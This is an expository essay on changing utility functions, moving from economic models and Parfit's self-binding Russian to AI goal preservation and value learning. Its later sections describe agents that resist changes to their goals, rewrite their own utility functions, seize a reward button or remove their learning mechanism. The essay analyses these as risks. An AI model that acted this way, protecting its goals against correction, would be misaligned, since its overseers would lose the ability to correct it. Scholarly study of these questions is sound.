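Suppose b is 100 and thieves take 800 units a month, so c = −800. The best choice is 50 hours, which yields 1,700 units. Both managers start by guessing 20 hours and produce 800 units. Each concludes that b̂ = 800/20 + 20 = 60 and chooses 30 hours for the second month.

Both managers now expect 900 units and get 1,300, a surprise of 400, so they raise b̂ to 73.3. The manager with fixed utility chooses half of that, 36.7 hours. For the other manager, the weight rises to (10/30) × (400/30) = 4.4, so she chooses (73.3 + 4.4)/2 = 38.9 hours.

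| Month | Hours, fixed utility | Output | Weight w, changing utility | Hours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 800 | 0 | 20 | 800 |
| 2 | 30 | 1,300 | 0 | 30 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 36.7 | 1,522 | 4.4 | 38.9 | 1,577 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 1,581 | 5.8 | 42.6 | 1,646 |
| Eventually | 40 | 1,600 | 6.0 | 43.9 | 1,663 |

A manager who comes to care about something other than output produces more output than one who doesn't. Cohen and Axelrod found this for a wide range of starting values, and got similar results with other production functions.

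### Why the change of taste helps

The theft is the same however many hours the machines run, but the manager's estimate treats it as if every hour were less productive. At 20 hours, a loss of 800 looks like a loss of 40 per hour, so she puts b at 60 when it is 100. At 30 hours the same loss is only 27 per hour, and output is better than she expected. Had she cut her hours, the loss per hour would have risen and output would have been worse than expected. In both cases the surprise is a sign that she undervalues production hours, and in both cases the rule raises w. With these production functions, each increase works out as

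wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = |c| × (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)² / (xₜ₋₁ × xₜ²)

which can't be negative as long as her hours are positive. If the hidden constant were a gain instead of a loss, she would overvalue production hours and the rule would lower w.

She chooses the same hours as a manager with fixed utility who believed that b was b̂ + w, so her change could also be described as a change of belief. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists can explain apparent changes of taste without any change in underlying preferences. In their account of fashion, for example, buyers always want social distinction, but the clothes that provide it change. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, reply that such explanations can require assumptions as arbitrary as the changes of taste they replace, and that an agent would have to update on the supposed new information by Bayes' rule.

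The manager's correction lasts because she holds it as a taste, the weight w, rather than as a belief about b. Once she has settled at 43.9 hours, her b̂ is about 82 and she correctly expects 1,663 units. If she believed instead that b was 88, she would expect about 1,926, see output fall 263 units short every month, and lower her estimate. Her updating rule would remove that helpful error, but it doesn't change w, because output is evidence about b and not about how much she likes production hours.

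### When the rule leads her astray

The rule works only when the manager is surprised, and a wrong belief doesn't always surprise her. If her first guess is 40 hours, she estimates b̂ = 80, chooses 40 hours again, and gets the 1,600 units she expects. Her weight stays at zero and she never finds the better choice of 50 hours. She does worse if her first guess is 10 hours. She then estimates b̂ = 20, chooses 10 hours again, and gets the 100 units she expects every month, when she could get 1,700.

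The weight can also rise too far. Suppose thieves take only 100 units and the first guess is 5 hours. The manager whose weight stays fixed ends up at 49 hours with an output of 2,399, almost the maximum of 2,400. For the manager whose weight changes, the jump from 5 to 40 hours brings a surprise of 700 units, which raises her weight to 15.3. She ends up at about 57 hours and produces 2,353. Whether the change helps therefore depends on the size of the theft relative to the error in the first guess.

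Surprises that have nothing to do with her choice do more damage. Suppose that, in the original example, a power cut destroys 900 units in the second month, just after she has raised her hours from 20 to 30. Output is 400 instead of 1,300, and her weight w falls to −5.6. A manager with fixed utility still ends up at 40 hours, because she recalculates b̂ from each month's result. But w is a running total, so the drop carries over into later months. The manager with changing utility cuts her hours to 18.9, does better than her new low estimate predicted, and comes to dislike production hours even more. She settles at 31 hours and an output of about 1,340, a sixth less than if her utility had never changed.

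Strohmaier makes a similar objection with a woman who finds a £50 note on a walk. The walk has gone better than expected, so a rule driven by surprise would change her preferences, though nothing about the walk gives her a reason to change them. He prefers an account based on the philosopher John Dewey, in which people reconsider what they want only when they run into a problem, and then try out new aims before committing to them. Strohmaier and Messerli add that an experience should change a person's preferences only if it is intense enough to outweigh her commitment to them, so that a paper cut, for example, couldn't make a student change her degree.

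An intensity threshold would not protect the manager from the power cut, because the power cut is a bigger surprise than the useful one it replaced. A trial period might protect her, since she could adopt the new weight provisionally, compare output over several months, and drop the weight if production failed to recover.

### Better off by which utility function?

Strohmaier points out that we can't compare the two managers by their utility, because a large w raises utility whatever happens to the factory. A manager with w = 60 would settle at about 75 hours and produce only 1,093 units, but her utility would be about 5,571. Cohen and Axelrod in effect compare output, which is also the manager's original utility function.

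In the first example, the changed manager does better by either utility function. She gets 1,663 to the fixed manager's 1,600 by the original function, and about 1,926 to 1,840 by the new one, which has a weight of 6. The choice of function matters once someone tells the manager about the theft. With her original utility she would now choose 50 hours and produce 1,700, but with her new utility she chooses 53 hours and produces 1,691. The taste that made up for her mistake now lowers her output, but 53 hours is the right choice by her new utility, so she has no reason of her own to give the taste up.

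### A better belief update

The manager could have done better by changing her beliefs. If she allowed for an unknown constant, she could rewrite the production function as y + x² = bx + c, which is a straight line. Her first two months give the points (20, 1,200) and (30, 2,200). The line through them has a slope of 100 and an intercept of −800, which gives her b and c. From the third month on, she would choose 50 hours and produce 1,700, more than either of Cohen and Axelrod's managers ever does. If output also varied at random, she would need more than two months, but her estimates would improve with time.

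This solution works only if she suspects that something is missing from her model and knows roughly what form it takes. Cohen and Axelrod's rule requires neither, and they offer it for situations too complex for anyone to list every relevant factor. Theft is a poor example of a factor people would miss, because a constant is the first thing most people would add to the equation. The case for changing her utility is stronger where she couldn't improve her model even if she suspected it was wrong.

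Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, ask why natural selection produced animals that want food and sex, and not only offspring. Suppose option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B leads to two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal that cared only about offspring, tried each option once and then stuck with the better result, choosing at random after a tie, would end up with B a third of the time. It has too few offspring in a lifetime to learn much from them. An inborn taste for A avoids the mistake. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes a similar result for artificial agents. In work by Sorg and colleagues, an agent with limited reasoning ability does better at its task when it pursues a reward other than the true one.

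### Utility that adapts to the range of rewards

An agent's utility may also need to change because she can't make fine distinctions. Robson and Robalino compare this to setting the range on a voltmeter. If the range is too high, the needle hardly moves, and if it is too low, the needle jams against the stop.

Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022) model this idea in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*. Each option has a true value between 0 and 1, and a few thresholds divide that scale into intervals. The agent can tell only which interval an option falls in, and the option's utility to her depends on how many thresholds its value exceeds. When offered two options, she chooses the one in the higher interval. If both fall in the same interval, she picks at random and is wrong half the time.

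With a single threshold x, and a probability F(x) that an option is worth less than x, her chance of choosing the worse option is

½F(x)² + ½(1 − F(x))²

The chance of a mistake is lowest when F(x) = ½, so the threshold should be at the median. Several thresholds should divide the options into equally likely groups. With nine thresholds, the manager makes a mistake 5% of the time.

If the options change, the thresholds are in the wrong places. Suppose the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The options then improve, and the chance of a value below x becomes x⁵. Two-thirds of them are now worth more than 0.8. The agent has only two intervals to tell these options apart, so her error rate rises to about 14%.

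Robson and colleagues show that a simple rule can fix this. Whenever an option falls between two thresholds, both thresholds move one small step towards each other. Options just below a threshold therefore move it down and options just above it move it up, and it stops drifting when the two are equally likely. Robson and colleagues prove that, as the steps get smaller, the thresholds settle where they minimise mistakes. Larger steps adapt faster but less precisely, so the best step size depends on how often circumstances change. The researchers suggest this is why people take years to adapt to living in a new place but adapt quickly to a game of poker for pennies.

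They simulated the improvement just described over 100,000 periods. Average utility jumped when the options improved, then sank back to its old level, although the options stayed better. An option worth 0.5, which used to be average, now had the lowest possible utility. This resembles the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people's happiness to return to its previous level after their lives improve. (The return is complete only if the rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. When Robson and colleagues modified it to take account of how much each mistake costs, average utility could end up above or below where it started.)

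The shopper's estimate of how much she likes bananas also changes with experience, but it moves towards a constant. If she came across only excellent fruit for a year, her estimate for bananas would have no reason to fall. In the threshold model it would fall, because an option's utility depends on what else has been on offer. Experience in that model changes which differences the agent can detect. She learns nothing about her tastes and never comes to prefer a worse option to a better one, whereas the factory manager can after a power cut.

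There is some evidence that people and animals adapt in this way. Robson and colleagues cite an experiment by Khaw and co-authors in which people bid more for an item if the items they had recently seen were worse. In a 1942 experiment, rats used to small rewards ran faster towards a large one than rats that had always received large rewards.

Adapted utility is a poor measure of how well someone is doing. Robson and colleagues note that doubling everyone's income would raise average utility only temporarily, which they see as a problem for proposals to judge a country by its average happiness. Adapted utility can also mislead the agent when she plans ahead. Her thresholds lag behind the rewards, so most rewards seem good while rewards are rising and disappointing while they are falling. In another simulation, rewards rose for 50,000 periods, jumped, and then fell at the same rate. Except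 briefly after the jump, utility was lower in the second half, even though the rewards were higher. An agent who foresees this and chooses the stream with the higher average utility will pick the rising one and receive lower rewards.

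## A young nobleman who expects his values to change

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young Russian of the nineteenth century who, unlike the factory manager, foresees that his values may change. He is a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. In case his ideals fade, he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking her is only "his corrupted later self".

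Suppose the young man assigns a utility of 10 to giving the land away and 0 to keeping it. He thinks there is a 40% chance that he will lose his ideals by middle age, in which case he would assign 0 to giving it away and 6 to keeping it. If he signs nothing, the peasants get the land only if his ideals last, so his expected utility is 6 by his present utility function. If he signs, it is 10. But if his ideals fade, he will wish he had not signed. He can't determine which of the two utility functions should decide by learning more about the estate.

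The calculation assumes that he would change his mind only because his values had changed. He might instead learn something, for example that moneylenders would soon take the land from the peasants. Suppose the gift would then be worth −20 by his present ideals. If the 40% consists of a 30% chance that his ideals fade and a 10% chance of bad news about moneylenders, signing is worth 7 and not signing is still worth 6. If the two chances are 20% each, signing is worth only 4. He would do better with a wife who consented after bad news and refused otherwise, which would be worth 9 with the first set of chances and 8 with the second. The promise he asks for rules this out, because she has to refuse whatever his reasons are.

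### Can the young man bind the older one?

Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A friend who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes can still refuse when he begs for one, because the smoker's judgement is clouded. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife can consistently refuse him only if she believes that he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

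Parfit thinks this belief can be reasonable. In his view, a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, which can weaken. When they have weakened enough, we may speak of an earlier and a later self. There are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning undermines the young man's plan. If the two selves are so separate that the older one can't release the wife from her promise, the younger one has no right to sign away the older one's inheritance. The wife will also have changed in twenty years, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. And if the man she married has ceased to exist, she is his widow and not the older man's wife, so a document that requires the wife's consent gives her no say.

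Beck's point about the inheritance relies on the principle that nobody can bind another person by a promise. But the young man signs a transfer of property, not a promise, and people's decisions about property often limit what others can do later, as when a father leaves his house to a charity instead of to his son. The young man's position is still weaker than the father's, because he doesn't own the land yet.

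Beck's other objection is harder to answer. The middle-aged man is no longer a socialist, but he keeps many of his memories, projects and traits, and his wife made her promise to the whole man. If his connection to his younger self comes in degrees, his right to release her from the promise should too, and Parfit gives no way to calculate how much of that right he still has.

### Changes of mind that come from discounting

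Economists have studied a simpler case, in which a person can predict that he will change his mind even though his ideals stay the same. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) starts from the fact that people often give less weight to a benefit the longer they must wait for it. Suppose someone divides the utility of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the number of days until he gets it. He can choose between a reward worth 10 on Saturday and one worth 15 on Sunday.

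| Day | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10/6 = 1.67 | 15/7 = 2.14 | Wait for the 15 |
| Friday | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 | Indifferent |
| Saturday | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | Take the 10 |

On Monday he plans to wait for the larger reward, and on Saturday he takes the smaller one. He has learned nothing in between.

This can't happen with exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each day of delay. If the factor is 0.6, then on Saturday the 15 is worth 9, so he takes the 10. On Monday the 10 is worth 0.78 and the 15 is worth 0.70, so he already prefers the 10. Moving both rewards five days further away multiplies both values by 0.6⁵ and leaves their order the same. Strotz proved that, when the weight on a reward depends on its delay, only a constant discount rate guarantees dynamic consistency, meaning that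 today's best plan will still seem best later.

Weights that depend on the calendar date don't cause reversals. Strotz gives the example of valuing champagne more on his birthday, 26 September. The extra weight is the same whether he is planning in March or in August. The medical program Protos followed this kind of rule, because it measured delay from the start of the emergency rather than from the time of each calculation.

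In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) reports that formulas like 1/(1 + t), known as hyperbolic discounting, have fit the behavior of both people and animals well in experiments. So people don't seem to discount at the constant rate that keeps plans consistent.

Someone who discounts hyperbolically can respond in several ways to the resulting changes in his preferences. Suppose he owns a bottle of wine that would give him a utility of 10 if he drank it today, 18 tomorrow or 33 the day after. Today he values these options at 10, 9 and 11, so he would like to wait two days. Tomorrow, though, he will value drinking the wine that day at 18 and waiting another day at 16.5, so he will prefer not to wait.

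- If he is naive, he expects to stick to his plan. He waits today and drinks the wine tomorrow, which by today's values is the worst of the three.
- If he is sophisticated, he sees that he won't last two days. His real choice is between 10 today and 9 tomorrow, so he drinks the wine now.
- If he can bind himself, he locks the bottle away for two days and gets 11. By today's values, the lock is worth 1 to him.

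Foresight doesn't always change what people do. Shefrin describes an example by the economist Robert Pollak, in which the utility of spending is the logarithm of the amount. Suppose a man has 330 roubles for three days and multiplies the utility of spending t days from now by 1/(1 + t). His best plan is to spend 180, then 90, then 60. But on the second day, with 150 left, he wants to spend 100 and leave 50. If he had foreseen this, he would still have spent 180 on the first day, because with logarithmic utility the best amount to spend now doesn't depend on how he will divide the rest. He could have kept to his original plan only by making a binding commitment.

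Strotz found many examples of such commitments, from savings clubs that paid poor interest to his own decision to take a nine-month salary in twelve instalments. He thought people would bind themselves even more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Uncertainty also gives the young Russian a reason not to bind himself, if there is a serious chance of bad news about moneylenders.

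Strotz would let people bind themselves in matters that begin a couple of years ahead. He reasons that a Mr Smith in the 1950s can weigh the Mr Smith of 1960 against the Mr Smith of 1970 as well as anyone else could, since both are too far off to tempt him. The Russian's inheritance is also several years away, but the distance doesn't make him impartial, because he has already sided against one of the men he might become.

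Strotz admits it is unclear whose wishes should count when a person disagrees with himself over time. He imagines a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. The eldest can tie up the money in a trust, or spend heavily on his favourites while he is in charge. An outsider who wanted to respect the owner's wishes wouldn't know which brother to listen to, and Strotz thinks the same problem arises with a single person at different dates.

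### Present, future or combined utility

Witsenhausen (1974), in *On the Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, considers a committee that makes long-range plans and reviews them regularly. His example is American energy policy. By 1973 people gave much more weight to the environment than they had in 1953, and he argues that planners in 1953 should have allowed for some change of this kind, even though they couldn't have predicted its extent.

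He thinks that in practice most planners follow what he calls assumed permanence, acting at each review as if their current preferences will last. If the Russian did this, he wouldn't pay even a small lawyer's fee for the document, because he would expect to give the land away when he inherited it. If his ideals then faded, he would keep the land. Parfit's Russian also judges the outcome by his present utility, but he correctly predicts that his later self may not judge it that way.

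Witsenhausen's alternative is the hindsight criterion, under which the committee chooses what it expects to approve of at the end. By this criterion the Russian should leave the document unsigned, because his later self can then give the land away if his ideals last or keep it if they fade. Witsenhausen says the criterion makes sense if there is a right answer and experience brings the committee closer to it. He calls this assumption optimistic, and thinks historians would accept it at best as a slight trend. The Russian doesn't accept it in his own case, since he expects his values to get worse.

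One compromise is to choose what the committee will approve of at the next election. The less far ahead the agent looks, the closer this comes to assumed permanence.

Houlding describes a model by C. C. White in which a decision maker knows the results of each choice but not how much weight she will later give to different aspects of those results. Suppose the Russian will give a weight of 0.8 to either equality or income and 0.2 to the other, but doesn't know which will get the larger weight. Giving the land away scores 10 for equality and 0 for income. Keeping it scores 0 for equality and 9 for income. Dividing it scores 6 for both.

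White considers three ways in which preferences might evolve. In the optimistic version, they change to make utility as high as possible. The Russian would then come to love whatever he had chosen, so giving the land away is worth 8, keeping it 7.2 and dividing it 6. In the pessimistic version, preferences change to make utility as low as possible, and the three options are worth 2, 1.8 and 6. If the weights are random and equally likely, they are worth 5, 4.5 and 6. So he should give the land away if he expects to grow content with his choice, and divide it if he expects to regret it or has no idea. But these figures are all future utilities, so the model doesn't help him decide how much his present ideals should count.

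Another approach is to combine the utilities. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of his past, present and future selves:

U = w₁ × u(past) + w₂ × u(present) + w₃ × u(future)

Pettigrew gives past selves some weight because the present self often benefits from sacrifices they made. Suppose the Russian was raised to revere the family estate, and as a boy would have assigned 8 to keeping it and 0 to giving it away. He is now sure that his ideals will fade. If he gives his past, present and future selves weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, giving the land away scores 5 and keeping it scores 0.8 + 2.4 = 3.2, so he should sign. If he shifts 0.2 of the weight from his present self to his future self, giving it away scores 3 and keeping it scores 4.4, so he shouldn't sign.

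The result depends on how each utility function is scaled as well as on the weights, as it did with the shopper's possible tastes. With the original weights, doubling the future self's utilities would raise the score for keeping the land to 5.6, above the 5 for giving it away. Witsenhausen calls sums of utilities from different dates arbitrary for this reason. Houlding's patient could at least compare a good result in one state of mind with a good result in another. The Russian would have to compare a landowner's satisfaction with a socialist's while he is a socialist himself.

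Shefrin shows that people who discount hyperbolically and plan as best they can around their future behaviour would prefer certain other plans at every date of their lives. Committing to such a plan would be in the interest of all their selves, so there would be no need to weigh one self's interests against another's. The Russian's document is different because his two selves want opposite things.

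The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a deeper difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she is one, and becoming one may change what she cares about. Paul argues that she therefore can't assign the outcome a utility in the usual way, and that even if she could, she wouldn't know whether to use her present preferences or those she would have as a parent. Pettigrew replies that she can use what other parents report to assign probabilities to the utility functions she might come to have, much as the traveller used her friend's opinion of Bangkok. That helps with her ignorance, but she still has to decide how much weight to give the new preferences.

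Her choice also determines which future self will exist, as it did for the jazz lover who was considering a move to a city where she would come to love opera. The Russian's problem is easier in this respect, because his ideals will last or fade whether or not he signs.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that most goal-directed artificial agents would behave like the young Russian. An agent considering a change to its utility function will predict what it would do afterwards and judge the results by its current one. His example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist rewrote its utility function so that it enjoyed burning them, it would destroy the books it now wants to preserve. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even if nobody designed it to care about its own utility function.

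Omohundro allows for exceptions. An agent might accept a different utility function if the current one took up too much of its storage, or if other agents could inspect its goals and the change would deter them from attacking it. In such cases the change serves the agent's existing goals. The factory manager's new taste for production hours did the same, because it raised output, which was all she originally cared about.

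Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They found that the conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Suppose a chess program has a 70% chance of winning and gets a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. It can rewrite its utility function so that every position is worth 1, but it would then play aimlessly and have a 5% chance of winning.

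- A hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. Rewriting gives it 1 and playing on gives it 0.7, so it rewrites.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but doesn't take into account that rewriting will change how it plays. It thinks it has a 70% chance of winning either way, so if rewriting costs nothing, it might do so by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts its later behaviour correctly. It compares 0.7 with 0.05 and leaves its utility function alone.

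Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for realistic agents, and the young Russian reasons like one. Assumed permanence corresponds to the ignorant agent, and the hindsight criterion to the hedonistic one. The hindsight criterion may suit a committee whose values improve with experience, but it is dangerous for an agent that can choose its own future utility function, because the agent can pick one that is easy to satisfy.

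"Harmless" here means harmless by the agent's original utility function. If its designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent would still have a reason to protect it, and some agents may therefore resist further learning about their goals. The result also assumes a perfectly rational agent. An agent that mispredicts the effects of a change could accept one it should have refused.

All these arguments assume an agent that already has a definite goal. The LessWrong discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* questions that assumption. (LessWrong is an online forum about rationality and AI, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities.) An agent built around one fixed final goal would avoid influences that might change that goal, but this doesn't explain why an agent would be built that way, and people mostly aren't. An AGI might be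 unsure about morality, as many people are, and change its mind in conversation.

One participant argues that real learning systems have something closer to a spread of possible goals, which depends heavily on context and shifts when they encounter new situations. Another agrees that complex training would make an AGI morally uncertain by default, but doubts that people could persuade an AGI much smarter than them to change its mind.

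This is a good objection to assuming that an advanced agent must have had a fixed goal from the start, but it is less reassuring about what such an agent would do later. The young Russian goes to a lawyer because his values are changeable. An agent whose goals shift with its situation could take similar precautions if, while one goal was dominant, it noticed the shifts and could stop them. Whether it would want to depends on whether it saw the changes as mistakes or improvements.

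### When reflection has positive expected value

People often welcome changes in their values that come from thinking things through. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that this kind of reflection is worth doing under certain conditions. It models reflection as dividing an option into more specific versions that the agent hadn't distinguished before.

Suppose a woman's best option is to spend a year working for her village, which she values at 5. On reflection, she sees that the work could be teaching, which she would value at 8, or keeping the accounts, which she would value at 2. Her original 5 was the average of the two, since she was equally likely to end up doing either. Now she can choose to teach, so reflecting has raised the value of her best option by 3.

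What she finds could be disappointing. Suppose she also has a job offer worth 4.5, and by reflecting she is equally likely to learn that the two kinds of village work are worth 9 and 5, or that they are worth 4 and 2. The averages are 7 and 3, so village work as a whole is still worth 5 before she reflects. She will pick the work worth 9 if it turns out to be available, and otherwise take the job, so her expected utility is (9 + 4.5)/2 = 6.75.

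The theorem depends on two main assumptions. The agent must be uncertain about what reflection will reveal, and her present valuation of an option must equal the average valuation she expects to have after reflecting. London and Mohseni call the second assumption the Refinement Reflection Principle. She can expect her valuation to change, but not to rise or fall on average, as with the traveller's beliefs about Bangkok. London and Mohseni's agent can discover distinctions she had never thought of, whereas the shopper started with a complete list of her possible tastes.

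The expected gain from each round of reflection also has to exceed the loss from doing it. If the expected gains from the first three rounds are 3, 1 and 0.4, and each round involves a loss of 0.5, she should stop after two rounds, with an expected net gain of 3.

London and Mohseni show that reflection can sometimes settle a conflict between values without anyone deciding how much each value matters. Suppose telling a friend an unwelcome truth scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, while staying silent scores 2 and 6. Reflection then separates telling him into two options. Telling him in private scores 9 and 7, and telling him in front of others scores 7 and −1. Telling him in private scores highest for both values. In other cases, reflection may only produce more options with the same conflict.

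It can help in disputes between people too. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and think that one can gain only at the other's expense. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The Russian might similarly compromise with his later self by giving away the fields and keeping the manor house. If the young man valued this compromise at 9 and the older man at 4, they would be much closer to agreement, although each would still prefer to get his own way entirely.

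The Russian expects his valuation to move in a particular direction, so the theorem doesn't imply that he should welcome the loss of his ideals. He values the gift at 10 today, but there is a 40% chance that he will come to value it at 0, so on average he expects to value it at 6. If he thought this change would come from understanding his values better, he should already have lowered his valuation to 6. He hasn't, because he thinks his later self would be corrupted rather than better informed. London and Mohseni distinguish their results from the transformative changes that Paul and Pettigrew discuss. Their agent works out more precisely what her existing commitments imply, whereas the Russian would be giving up his.

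Even a change with no expected direction could be bad for him. Suppose he values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 9, and someone offers him a pill that will change his valuation of giving it away to 14 or 6 with equal probability, so the average is still 10. After taking the pill, he would give the land away if the new valuation was 14 and keep it if it was 6, for an average of (14 + 9)/2 = 11.5 by his new valuations. But by his present ones he would get (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5, which is less than the 10 he can have without the pill. The higher figure is a reason to take the pill only if it makes his valuations more accurate, which careful thought might do but a random change wouldn't.

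## Two designs for agents with an unknown utility function

The designers of an artificial agent can decide in advance what should change its estimate of its utility function, and two designs from the early 2010s do this in different ways. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gives the agent a pool of candidate utility functions, which it weighs using evidence. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives the agent one utility function, defined in terms of a model of the world that the agent has yet to learn.

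### Three decision rules

Dewey reaches his design by way of two simpler ones. In all three, the agent considers every interaction history h that might follow from an action, meaning the full record of what it has done and observed up to some final time. It then takes the action with the highest expected score. The rules differ in how they score a history:

1. Summed reward: r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ
2. A fixed utility function: U(h)
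3. An average over the pool: P(U₁|h)U₁(h) + P(U₂|h)U₂(h) + …

The first rule describes a reinforcement-learning agent. Dewey objects that its goal is reward, which is not what people want from it. If a cleaning robot gets its reward when its owner presses a button, it would get at least as much reward by taking the button. The second rule removes the reward. If U counts clean rooms, the robot gains nothing from the button, but its designers must score every possible history before they switch it on.

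*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) shows how this can go wrong in an early proposal of Hibbard's for a machine that seeks out signs of human happiness, such as smiles and cheerful voices. The machine could get its highest score by building vast numbers of tiny animatronic figures that imitate happy people. Its goal doesn't include the figures' size or moral worth, so it would push both to whatever extreme allowed the highest count. If the designers insisted on real people, the machine could drug people to make them seem happy, and if the designers banned drugs, it could stimulate people's brains directly.

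Under the third rule, the designers supply the pool of utility functions and a rule for how evidence changes their probabilities, so they don't have to choose one function. The agent then applies that rule to the evidence it observes. Dewey calls this agent a value learner.

### The sandwich drone

Suppose a drone has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. One of its two candidate utility functions gives 1 for a delivery to the home and 0 for a delivery to the workplace, and the other does the reverse. The drone assigns each a probability of 0.5 of being correct. It can find out where the customer is, but doing so lowers its utility by 0.1.

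If the drone judged its options by its present mixture of the two functions, a delivery to either place would score 0.5. Checking first would score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, because the mixture would still value both places equally, so the drone would deliver without checking. Dewey's rule instead scores each history by the probabilities the drone would hold at the end of it. After the check, one function has a probability of 1, so delivering to the right place is worth 1 and checking first scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The shopper reasoned the same way when she valued her second piece of fruit by what the first would have taught her.

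Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which also judged the future by its later utility function, rewrote that function to make it easy to satisfy. The drone can't gain in this way, because the probabilities P(U|h) are part of its definition. Tampering with its own memory would change its score only if the evidence rule counted tampering as evidence. (Dewey also thought that a value learner could not deliberately push its probabilities towards a function it liked, but this is true only of some evidence rules.)

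### One fixed function after all

Dewey's average is itself a utility function of the history, as Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out. The drone's version is short enough to write down:

| History | Score |
|---|---|
| Checks, finds the customer is at home, flies there | 0.9 |
| Checks, finds the customer is at home, flies to the workplace | −0.1 |
| Flies to either place without checking | 0.5 |

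(The first two scores are the same with home and work swapped.) These numbers don't change as the drone learns, so the third rule is a special case of the second. Hibbard concludes that we may as well use the single function unless the evidence rule contains some specific mechanism.

This is the same rewriting that turned a woman's changing taste in evenings out into one function over her whole life. The drone's preferences over histories are constant, so it has no reason to stop itself from learning. A pool and an evidence rule are also much easier for the designers to write down than a score for every history.

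But the evidence rule is now as fixed as the utility function was under the second rule. If the evidence rule treats any message from the customer's phone as proof of where the customer is, a thief with the phone can redirect the sandwich, and no later observation will make the drone distrust such messages. The drone's designers would have had to allow for stolen phones from the start.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

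No real agent could work through every history up to a distant final time. It would have to stop the calculation early, and this can bring back the inconsistency that Strotz found in people.

Suppose the drone makes ten deliveries a day and counts only those made today and in the next two days. Maintenance on Wednesday would mean four fewer deliveries that day, but without it the drone can't fly on Thursday. On Monday the drone counts deliveries up to Wednesday and prefers to skip maintenance, 30 to 26. On Tuesday it will count deliveries up to Thursday and prefer maintenance, 26 to 20. If it foresees this on Monday, it can rewrite itself so that on Tuesday it still ignores deliveries after Wednesday, which gains it four deliveries by Monday's count.

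An agent that uses a rough approximation to its utility function has a similar reason to keep that approximation fixed, because a more accurate one would look like a corruption of its values when judged by the current one. Dewey's exact rule avoids this problem by scoring everything from the same final time, but an agent that approximates the rule may not be as willing to learn.

### Learning from labelled examples

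Dewey's value learner can in principle learn any utility function, provided the designers tell it what counts as evidence. Specifying the evidence was easy for the drone, but it is much harder when the agent is supposed to learn what makes a human life go well.

Soares considers agents that learn from labelled training data. Nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats in a video, but a program can learn to recognise them from labelled pictures. Similarly, people could rate some outcomes, and the agent could generalise from those ratings to unrated outcomes.

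Suppose the examples give high ratings to happy people and low ratings to people suffering pointlessly. They fit the hypothesis that happy people are valuable and the hypothesis that human-shaped objects which declare themselves happy are valuable equally well. The second hypothesis could lead the agent to build animatronic figures. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.7 for the second hypothesis and 0.3 for the first, a thousand more examples of the same kind won't change those probabilities, because both hypotheses predict every rating. A single example of such a figure with a low rating would rule out the second hypothesis, but the people choosing the examples may never think of including one.

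Soares compares this to an old parable about a program that learned to pick out photographs of woods with a tank hidden in them. It did well even on photographs held back from training, then failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny day, so the program had learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Soares would like the agent to notice such ambiguities and ask about them, but the examples will be ambiguous in countless ways. The agent might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and the programmers might lose interest before it asks whether happy people need brains. It might be able to use a detailed model of human beings to work out which questions matter to them, but Soares leaves open how to make it do so.

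The agent may also prefer to stop learning. Suppose it currently rates a world of animatronic figures at 10 and a world of happy people at 8, and predicts that further examples would lower the first rating to 0. If it judges by its present ratings, it does better by removing its learning mechanism, because it will then pursue the world it rates 10 instead of the one it rates 8. A Bayesian agent would not be in this position, since it can't expect evidence to lower its ratings on average. Soares's agent gets its ratings from a trained classifier, and it can predict how the classifier will change without changing its ratings now. In 2015 he knew of no complete proposal for an agent that would reliably leave its learning mechanism alone.

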